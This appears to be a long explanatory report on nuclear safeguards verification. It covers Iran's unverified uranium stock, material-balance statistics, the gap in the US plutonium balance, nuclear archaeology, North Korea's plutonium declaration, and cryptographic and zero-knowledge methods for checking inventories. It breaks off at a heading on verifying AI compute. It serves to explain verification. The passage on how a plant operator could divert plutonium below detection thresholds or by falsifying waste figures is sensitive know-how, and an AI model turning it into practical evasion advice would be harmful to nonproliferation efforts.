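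Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimates in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this. It based its estimate for the other 8 kg on information from Iran and the plants' past operating records. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichment in the same chemical form.

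Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the 60% material needs only a little more work. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said the material could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. He added that this doesn't mean Iran has a bomb.

Sampling is of little use with a stock like this. Rauf estimates that it would fit in 16 or more cylinders. With 16, each would hold about 28 kg, and two would hold roughly one bomb's worth by Grossi's estimate. If one cylinder were false, an inspector who opened 15 of the 16 would have only a 94% chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore need to account for every cylinder, and before the war they could do much of this by checking tags and seals.

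As the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and said it would explain them later. Iran may have moved the cylinders. The agency stopped its inspections that day and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Even if every seal is still intact, the agency can't learn anything from the seals until an inspector can examine them.

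Some inspections resumed. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, a research reactor in Tehran and other undamaged facilities. The IAEA (2025) told its board that November that restoring full inspections, including at the bombed sites, would require more engagement. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the next day. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported in late February 2026 that Iran had still admitted inspectors to undamaged facilities for a time, but none of these visits allowed the agency to verify the 440.9 kg.

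The IAEA could only watch the bombed sites in commercial satellite photographs. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The agency could not tell from the photographs whether the drivers were removing cylinders, clearing rubble or sealing the tunnels against another attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more. Since then Iran has let the agency inspect only Bushehr. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors learn nothing there about the more highly enriched uranium that worries the agency.

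The latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026, changes little. The agency still cannot verify the size, location or condition of Iran's uranium stock. It "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published an abridged Persian text of the report, stresses that this doesn't prove Iran has diverted anything. That is correct, but the report doesn't show that the uranium is still where it was either. In June, Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that it had not moved.

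The report also expresses growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it for the first time on the day the bombing began, and they still have not been there. The IAEA lists the plant as a declared facility but does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

### What it would take to count again

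If Iran let inspectors back in now, the IAEA would have to find each cylinder, check its tag against prewar records and measure the contents, rather than carry on from its old figures. Rauf warns of unexploded bombs, toxic uranium compounds and uranium scattered through broken concrete. He suggests that agency teams help Iran recover and catalogue the material and sort it by composition and enrichment, until both have a usable set of accounts. He thinks this is feasible, but that doubts might persist about whether Iran's declarations were correct and complete.

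One likely difficulty is that only part of the uranium will be recovered. If Iran showed inspectors 400 kg and said that bombs had scattered the other 40.9 kg, the missing uranium would be nearly enough for one weapon by Grossi's estimate. Inspectors could look for traces of uranium in the rubble, but they might not be able to tell whether 10 kg or 40 kg had been lost there. Before the war, they could have settled the question quickly by checking the tags and seals.

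The gap is longer for Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Before the attacks, inspectors had counted more than 20,000 of them at the three enrichment plants. But inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so they don't know how many others Iran has built. New cameras in the workshops would record only future production, so the agency would need old records or some other way to estimate output for the years in between.

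Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work. These objections have some merit, because an accurate declaration of where the cylinders are would give an attacker a list of targets if it leaked. Grossi has had to promise that his inspectors will try to protect confidential information. The agency answers that the safeguards agreement stays in force whatever the circumstances, and that Iran must report what happened to the material.

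Both sides may be sincere, but delay also hurts Iran, because the longer the cylinders go uncounted, the harder it becomes to show that nobody has touched them. The IAEA has proposed "gradual measures", under which inspectors could return in stages.

According to Tabnak's text, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June 2026 that provided for diluting the stock of enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, before any dilution had begun.

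## Can production records reveal what was never declared?

When the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium, it knew how much it was looking for. Inspectors have no such figure for material a country never declared. To get one, they can estimate how much the country has ever made and try to account for all of it. They start with the factory's records, but they can also examine the factory itself, because decades of plutonium production leave physical traces that are hard to remove.

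### Balancing the books at a plutonium plant

At intervals, a plant's operator draws up a material balance, which the IAEA writes as

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the start, and X is everything that production and deliveries added after that. Y is everything that left through shipments, use and recorded losses, and PE is the stock measured at the end. The result, MUF, is the "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, takes in 1,000 kg, ships 985 kg and throws away 5 kg as waste. It should have 60 kg left. If the operator finds only 57 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

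MUF should be zero in a store that holds only countable items, such as finished fuel rods, and the IAEA investigates any other result. A tally of the world's AI chips should in principle balance in the same way. But in plants that process powders and liquids, the agency expects some MUF, which can be positive or negative. It estimates from operating experience that the standard error of a balance is about 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and 25% for waste stores.

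The IAEA judges whether such errors matter by using the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the uranium-235 it contains. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

Measurement error limits how small a theft inspectors can reliably detect from the accounts. If the error is 1%, MUF at the plant that takes in 1,000 kg a year has a standard error of 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. If inspectors want a false alarm only 1% of the time, they can investigate only when MUF exceeds about 23 kg. If someone stole 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%. The thief would have to take about 36 kg, or four and a half significant quantities, before inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing.

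If the plant closed its books five times a year, after every 200 kg, each balance would have a standard error of 2 kg, and a theft of 8 kg all at once would almost certainly raise an alarm. But a thief could take 1.6 kg in each period, and each balance would again have only a 6% chance of raising an alarm. The operator could also falsify the waste figure. By recording 13 kg of waste instead of 5 kg, he could remove 8 kg of plutonium without changing the MUF. Because waste is hard to measure, inspectors would have trouble proving that the entry was false.

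### America's missing 2.4 tonnes

The U.S. plutonium accounts do not balance either. The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) covers all the plutonium the government made or acquired over 65 years.

| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Made in production reactors | 103.4 |
| Obtained from research reactors, industry and other countries | 8.3 |
| Used in war and nuclear tests | −3.4 |
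| Discarded as waste | −7.8 |
| Lost to decay and nuclear reactions, or sent to others | −2.8 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| **Amount that should remain** | **97.8** |
| **Amount in the inventory** | **95.4** |
| **Inventory difference** | **2.4** |

"Inventory difference" is the American term for MUF. The missing 2.4 tonnes equal 300 significant quantities. The department had reported a difference of 2.8 tonnes in its first published accounts, which ran to 1994. It reduced this by 0.4 tonnes when workers recovered plutonium while clearing out two old weapons sites, Hanford in Washington State and Rocky Flats in Colorado.

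The department thinks much of the remaining gap is plutonium that left in the waste. Rocky Flats sent its waste to Idaho for burial, and in the 1950s and 1960s its staff could not measure the contents of the containers accurately. Their records showed 333 kg of plutonium in the waste from 1954 to 1970, but a later study estimated 1,101 kg. Entering the higher figure in the national accounts would explain most of the 0.9 tonnes missing at Rocky Flats.

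The department's estimates of the plutonium in the waste total 9.7 tonnes, 1.9 tonnes more than the books show as discarded. If those estimates are right, they would explain most of the national gap too. But the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a preliminary estimate from an American think tank, put the discarded plutonium at 12.7 tonnes. With that figure, the inventory difference becomes −2.5 tonnes, which would mean that the government had kept, used and discarded more plutonium than it acquired. Its production figures would then have to be too low as well. A balance close to zero can therefore result from two large errors that cancel out.

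The department had full access to its own plants and records, and good reason to find the plutonium. A foreign inspector given the same accounts in a baseline declaration could not tell from them whether the 2.4 tonnes were in Idaho's burial pits or in a bunker. UN inspectors had the same difficulty with Iraq's munitions.

### Measuring a reactor's lifetime output

Owners can also forge records. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, warned that people who knew a plant well could invent a consistent false history for it. Inspectors might catch a forgery on paper by testing the age of the ink, but computer files are easier to alter without leaving a trace. Fetter proposed checking records against physical evidence left in reactors and enrichment plants, which he called nuclear archaeology.

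The method for reactors works because the same neutrons that make plutonium also alter the reactor itself. When a uranium atom splits in a production reactor, it releases 2.4 neutrons on average. One of these splits another atom, and uranium-238 absorbs about one more and turns into plutonium. Many production reactors have a large core of graphite, which slows the neutrons down. The owner can remove and hide the fuel, but the graphite normally stays for the reactor's whole life.

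Graphite contains traces of other elements, including calcium. Now and then an atom of calcium-40 absorbs a neutron and becomes calcium-41, which is almost absent in nature. Half of any calcium-41 is still there after 103,000 years, so nearly all that the reactor ever made remains in the graphite. The ratio of the two isotopes is approximately

calcium-41 / calcium-40 ≈ σ × Φ

Here Φ is the fluence, the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre at that spot. The cross section, σ, measures how readily calcium-40 absorbs a neutron, and is about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres. Forty years at half capacity would give a fluence of very roughly 10²², so about 0.4% of the calcium-40 would have changed. If an inspector found 0.2%, she would know that this part of the core had received about half that fluence. Because she measures a ratio, she doesn't need to know how much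 calcium the graphite contained.

Inspectors need to choose the isotope carefully. Carbon-14 is unreliable in graphite because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as from carbon. Eight parts per million of nitrogen would produce as much carbon-14 as the graphite itself, and the amount of nitrogen changes while the reactor is in use.

Inspectors need samples from many points, because the centre of a core receives far more neutrons than the edge. Fetter thought several dozen would be enough, while *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the number at several hundred. Inspectors use a computer model of the reactor to convert the fluence at each point into an amount of plutonium made nearby. Heasler, Burr and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium (Pu) produced*, fit a three-dimensional surface to these local estimates and add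 up the plutonium over the whole reactor. They start from the shape that the physics predicts and adjust it where the samples differ.

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed this approach into the graphite isotope ratio method. *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements* calls the results of a first experiment encouraging enough to plan a test on a whole reactor. In 1997 the laboratory published a plutonium estimate for Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (Gesh, 2004) states that inspectors can estimate a reactor's total output accurately without a detailed operating history, though having one reduces the uncertainty.

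Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10%, which he conceded might seem optimistic. He thought laboratories could measure the isotopes to within a few percent, and that the larger errors would come from the computer model and incomplete information about the reactor. Heasler, Gerlach and colleagues later made the uncertainty more explicit in *GUM Analysis for TIMS and SIMS Isotopic Ratios in Graphite* (2007). They used ratios of uranium, plutonium and boron in the graphite, and carried the error in each measurement through to the final estimate. An inspector can then report a range and her confidence in it, which is more useful than a single figure for deciding whether a declaration is false.

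More recent research also uses the waste left over from separating plutonium. The isotopes in that waste depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and how long ago it came out. Researchers compare the measured isotopes with those that various possible histories would have produced, as in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024). Several histories may fit the same sample, so the aim is to find which ones remain plausible. Inspectors can narrow them down further with operating records and measurements from the reactor. A forger would then have to make the records, the waste and the graphite all agree. Published demonstrations have relied largely on simulated cases, so it is still unclear how well this would work on a tank of old, mixed waste.

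Even a perfect graphite measurement gives only a total, without showing when the reactor made the plutonium or where it is now. A reactor can also use its spare neutrons to make tritium, another weapons ingredient, and the core looks much the same afterwards. A government with less plutonium than its reactor's fluence implies could therefore claim that it had made tritium instead. Fetter saw this as a problem mainly for reactors that use heavy water rather than graphite.

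Uranium enrichment plants have no core to sample, so Fetter suggested testing the depleted uranium they leave behind. A thousand kilograms of it could come from making 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel. For the same amount of uranium-235, depleted uranium from weapons production contains about a tenth less of a rare isotope, uranium-234, than depleted uranium from fuel production. But natural ores can differ by that much too, so inspectors also need to know where the uranium came from. The owner could also hide the depleted uranium, although Fetter calculated that concealing a tenth of America's highly enriched uranium production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium.

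*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an estimate that past production of enriched uranium is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons. It proposes testing the plastic PTFE (Teflon) from inside enrichment equipment. Uranium gives off alpha particles that damage the plastic, and different isotopes damage it to different depths. In laboratory tests, researchers could distinguish between the damage expected from making weapons-grade uranium and the damage expected from making reactor fuel, even at the low doses that would result from producing enough for one weapon.

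### How much could a country still hide?

Suppose a country declares that it has made 100 tonnes of plutonium, and inspectors who sample its reactors also estimate 100 tonnes, with a standard error of 2%, or 2 tonnes. The one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, or about 103.3 tonnes. So although the two figures match, the inspectors can't exclude 3.3 tonnes of undeclared plutonium, or about 410 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

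The same calculation gives very different results for programmes of different sizes:

| Estimated output | Standard error | Undeclared amount not excluded | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 10% | 16.4 tonnes | about 2,060 |
| 100 tonnes | 2% | 3.3 tonnes | about 410 |
| 1 tonne | 2% | 33 kg | about 4 |
| 40 kg | 10% | 6.6 kg | less than 1 |

Nuclear archaeology is thus most useful for small programmes. With a rough measurement of a 40 kg programme, inspectors could rule out enough hidden material for a bomb. To do the same for a 100-tonne programme, they would need a standard error of about 0.005%, far smaller than Fetter thought possible.

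A large programme usually has several reactors, which could reduce the error in the estimate of its total output. If ten reactors each made 10 tonnes and the errors in the ten estimates were independent, they would partly cancel. The standard error of the total would fall to about 0.6 tonnes, and the amount inspectors couldn't exclude would fall to about one tonne. But an error that affects every reactor in the same direction doesn't average out. The cross section of calcium-40 is a possible source, since the value Fetter used was uncertain by about 5%. Inspectors could reduce such errors by testing the method on a reactor whose output they already know.

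### North Korea's ninety grams

North Korea's small programme shows how much inspectors can learn from traces of plutonium and how much they may still not know. In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium only once at its main plant in Yongbyon, in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small graphite reactor. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), it declared that the rods had contained about 130 grams of plutonium, and that it had recovered about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb, and lost the rest in processing.

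Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handled the purified plutonium, and sent the samples to laboratories. The laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241. Separation removes the americium that has already built up, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago somebody purified it. If x is the amount of americium-241 and y the amount of plutonium-241 that is left, the time since separation is

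t = −(1/λ) × ln(y / (x + y))

Plutonium-241 decays into americium at roughly 5% a year (the decay constant λ is about 0.053 per year). Suppose a laboratory analysed a sample in mid-1992 and found that 10% of the plutonium-241 had turned into americium. The plutonium would then have been separated about two years earlier, in mid-1990, as North Korea said. A sample with 5% would point to 1991, and one with 15% to 1989. The IAEA's actual measurements pointed to distinct rounds of separation in all three years.

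The waste and the declared plutonium also contained plutonium isotopes in different proportions, although the proportions should have matched if both came from the same rods. The isotopes also showed that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

North Korea replied that the waste had mixed with waste from a 1975 experiment, and that the inspectors had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some officials at the IAEA and in the American government thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies. Workers had also cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and spoiled the dating. But the inspectors found the same inconsistencies in samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, which made for a very strong case that the declaration was false.

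It did not show how much plutonium was missing, because the dating method measures the age of a sample and not the size of the batch it came from. A smear of plutonium from 1989 could be left over from ten grams or from ten kilograms. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, part of a history of the agency, notes that only further investigation could show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. (The DPRK is North Korea's official name.)

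Albright set an upper limit by estimating how much plutonium the reactor might have made. It had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to replace between half and all of its 50 tonnes of fuel. From the isotopes in the samples, he estimated that each tonne held nearly 0.3 kg of plutonium, so the fuel removed could have contained 7 to 14 kg. If the plant recovered 90% of this, North Korea had 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005* later put the maximum at about 10 kg. The lower limit was still the declared 90 grams, less than a hundredth of the highest estimate.

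The IAEA had two ways to narrow this range, and North Korea blocked both. The first was to inspect two camouflaged sites that looked like nuclear waste stores in American satellite images. The waste might have revealed how much fuel the plant had processed, but North Korea refused to let inspectors examine the sites. The second was to test the fuel still in the reactor. Rods from known positions should have shown eight years of use if they had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, but only five if they had been replaced in 1989. The inspectors wanted to select a few hundred rods for testing, but in May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded nearly all the fuel in about a month and offered samples from the storage pond instead. The IAEA refused the offer because nobody could tell by then which part of the core a rod had come from.

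That October, the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the separation plant under IAEA supervision and to postpone the full check of the 1992 declaration. Fischer thinks Washington could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but could not accept its making more. The choice seems reasonable, since the hidden stock was probably enough for one or two bombs, while the fuel just unloaded contained enough for another four or five.

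The check never took place. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency concluded in 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify the declaration, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December 2002 and reported its first nuclear test in October 2006.

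## Can a party prove its inventory without exposing its secrets?

North Korea had plutonium to hide when it kept inspectors away from its suspected waste sites, but governments also refuse inspections when they have nothing banned to hide, because an inspector checking a base for banned missiles also sees how well it is guarded and how little ammunition it has. Researchers have used cryptography and physics to design ways of proving parts of an inventory while keeping the rest secret, but none of these methods can prove that the inventory is complete.

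### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. One side needs enough access to catch cheating, while the other needs to be sure that the access won't help anyone attack or outbuild it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In a simplified form of their model, a state has no reason to arm secretly if

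[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the state loses if its rival learns of the cheating. G is the gain from getting the weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the state will comply only if τ is at least 44%. But if any monitoring that raised τ above 30% would also show the rival how to win a war, no level of access would suit both sides.

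A test that showed inspectors only whether the state was arming would be valuable because the two sides could then always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The rival could watch as closely as it liked and would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement.

In Iraq, the places inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam Hussein relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive sites.

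Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspection might reveal that its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". That discovery might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

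The United States had a similar problem in the early 1980s, when it proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

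The trade-off does not fully explain the failure in Iraq. Until 1995 Iraq was also protecting a biological weapons programme it denied having. Coe and Vaynman think enough inspectors could have satisfied Washington, and point to the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that such a search was possible. But that group worked in an occupied country, and access alone could not replace Iraq's missing records. Their model also leaves out false alarms, which they acknowledge would make a deal harder to sustain.

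Others put more weight on what governments want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, in which case safer inspections would not help much. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, argues that American leaders favoured arms control when they expected to gain an advantage from it. For example, President Eisenhower's plan for mutual surveillance flights promised much intelligence about the Soviet Union, which depended on hiding its weakness. According to a New Books Network summary of her 2026 book, Vaynman now also argues that uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

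### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

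| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements | Nuclear material: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: agreements checked by each side's own intelligence | Anti-satellite weapons: talks but no agreement |

Limits on anti-satellite weapons are hard to verify because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and inspecting the spacecraft could reveal secrets. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that cooperative inspection of space systems could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing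 sensitive information.

Nuclear plants are also hard to judge from outside, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are isolated from most other military activity, so an inspector at one learns little about tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

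Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, divided into 29 cases because some changed over time, and rated 23 of the cases as strong support for their theory. They graded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, though, and some ratings are generous. For example, they count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, but governments may not have wanted to limit cars and lorries.

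Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why the superpowers were able to agree on missile limits in the early 1970s, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves became easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union put them in hardened silos while its space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. If they are right, a state can make verification easier by keeping its military and civilian equipment visibly separate.

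They expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of systems that states want to keep secret. However, they excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, so they did not test whether states could agree to count chips.

### A sealed list

A government may be willing to declare its weapons eventually but afraid to reveal where they all are at the start of negotiations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that the government write the whole list first, commit to it, and open the entries one at a time. The scheme uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string.

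Suppose the army with the depot and the barn divides its territory into four squares. For each square, it writes an entry, adds a secret random number and hashes the two together. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Square | Entry | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (depot) | 1,000 shells | 58213… | a91f |
| 2 (barn) | 100 shells | 90417… | 3c07 |
| 3 | Nothing | 27760… | e5b2 |
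| 4 | Nothing | 61358… | 70d4 |

The army then joins a91f to 3c07 and hashes the pair to get 8be6. It does the same with e5b2 and 70d4 and gets 14fa. It then hashes 8be6 and 14fa together to get d273. The army gives its rival only d273, which commits the army to all four entries.

To open square 1, the army reveals the entry "1,000 shells", the random number for that square, and the hashes 3c07 and 14fa. The rival calculates a91f from the entry and the random number, combines it with 3c07 to get 8be6, and combines that with 14fa. If the result is d273, the entry was on the original list. The rival still doesn't know what the army wrote for the other three squares.

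The random numbers stop the rival from reading those entries early. Without them, the rival could hash "nothing", "1 shell", "2 shells" and so on until one result matched 3c07, which would take a laptop a fraction of a second. Squares 3 and 4 would also have identical hashes, which would suggest both were empty. With a random number of 256 binary digits, the rival would have to test about 10^77 numbers for each guess at an entry.

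The hash also stops the army from changing an entry later. To claim that square 1 had always held 900 shells, it would need a new random number that made "900 shells" produce a91f as well. Finding one would take about 65,000 attempts with four-character hashes like these, but about 10^77 with a real hash of 256 binary digits. An army that prepared two matching versions before committing would need only about 10^38 attempts, which is still far more than any computer could make.

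These figures assume that the hash function has no flaw. Researchers have broken an older function, SHA-1, by making two different PDF files with the same hash. Philippe, Glaser and Felten therefore suggest that each side choose a function it trusts and that the two functions be combined, so that the commitment holds if either is sound.

The proposal for North Korea would lay a grid of 151,200 points over the map, roughly one for each square mile. The paper cites an estimate of 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the entries would read "nothing". The commitment to the whole list would fit on a slip of paper that diplomats could carry, and North Korea would need to supply 18 other hashes to open one entry. Each entry would also include a random number from the inspectors, to prove that North Korea had not prepared it earlier. An entry could have layers, so North Korea could reveal the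 type of site first and the number of warheads only just before an inspection.

### When the barn is marked "nothing"

If the army had written "nothing" for the barn, all the hashes would still match. Opening square 2 would prove only that the army had written "nothing" from the beginning. A commitment shows that a declaration hasn't changed since it was made, but not that it is correct or complete.

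Philippe, Glaser and Felten accept this and would combine the escrow with inspections. If the United States suspected a site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would open that entry. If the entry declared a site, inspectors could visit it later as planned. If the entry declared no site there, they would need a special inspection to check. This arrangement gives a government a reason to declare everything at the start. Without the escrow, a government disclosing its sites in stages could leave one out until somebody found it, then claim it had been next on the list.

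The country being inspected might not want its rival to ask about too many squares, since each answer reveals a little more of the map. The rival also reveals its suspicions when it asks. The agreement would need to limit the number of questions, but a tight limit would leave more places to hide things.

The escrow also postpones disclosure rather than avoiding it. A government would probably open its least sensitive sites first, and might still refuse to open the most important ones when only those remained. It could also move weapons after making the list, so the proposal includes a freeze on movements between sites, monitored by satellite.

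Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, suggested using the idea for warheads because most states were reluctant to make baseline declarations. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that would let a country prove it was obeying treaty limits without revealing the underlying data, although the calculation would leave out any warhead that had no passport.

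A country could also use a sealed list without a treaty partner. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how a country could promise to limit its deployed silo-based missiles and periodically show that some silos were empty. A public random number generator would help choose the silos, and satellites would photograph them. These checks could be convincing evidence about the silos, but they wouldn't show whether the country had missiles in a warehouse.

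### Is there a warhead in the box?

Even a complete list of warheads is of little use if some of the objects are fakes. New START's inspectors counted covered objects on missiles, but if a treaty required countries to dismantle individual warheads, inspectors would need to know that each one was real. They couldn't simply take it apart or study its radiation, because either could reveal how to build a warhead.

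One answer is an information barrier, a machine that measures an object, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or red light. It could check for general features, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but a lump of plutonium in a box might pass that test. A stricter test compares each object with a template, a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, and shows a green light if the two match.

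Both sides have to trust the machine. The owner of the warheads may fear that it secretly records their design, while the inspectors may fear that the owner has rigged it to indicate a pass. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) explain in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that building a machine that satisfies both has proved difficult.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that would never record the secret. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Their test sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto a row of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern on the detectors would normally form a rough picture of the inside.

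To hide that picture, the owner privately exposes the detectors to neutrons before the test. Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish at 1,200 counts. If a genuine warhead lets through 500 counts at one point and 800 at another, the owner preloads the two detectors with 700 and 400. After the test both show about 1,200, as they would if the beam had passed through empty air. The inspectors learn that the object matches but nothing about its shape. If a fake let through 650 counts at the first point, that detector would show about 1,350, and the excess of 150 would be more than four times the usual random variation.

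The owner could try to cheat by preparing detectors that match the fake. The inspectors therefore decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the genuine reference warhead. Suppose the owner presents nine identical fakes and the reference, with nine sets of detectors prepared for the fakes and one for the reference. There is a one in ten chance that the inspectors happen to pair them all correctly. If a wrong pairing has a 10% chance of passing unnoticed, the owner's overall chance of success is

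0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

This falls to about 4% if the inspectors repeat the test once with a new random assignment. A failed attempt may also expose part of the design, because the counts are no longer even. An honest owner who prepares the detectors badly runs the same risk.

Philippe and colleagues built a simple version in 2016. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there were no electronics to rig or hack. In place of warheads, they used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal cover. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, and found that the method could confirm a match and detect significant differences. But they used only seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy. A real inspection would need more angles and energies to catch a carefully made fake.

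*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a test of another template method. The method uses radiation that particular isotopes absorb and re-emit, so it could help detect a fake with the right shape but the wrong material.

All these comparisons depend on a genuine template. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could take the reference warhead from a missile in active service, where a country is unlikely to keep dummies. The 2017 experiment did not solve this problem, because a full solution would require classified knowledge of who has had custody of a country's warheads. Even with a genuine template, inspectors can test only the warheads that the owner brings them.

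## What would an agreement on AI training compute declare and check?

Inspectors of missiles, warheads or uranium usually have a treaty that says what a country must declare. At the end of November 2026, no international agreement limited AI training compute, so there was no declaration to check, but researchers had described in some detail what a declaration should contain and had begun to measure how well outsiders could check it.

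### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

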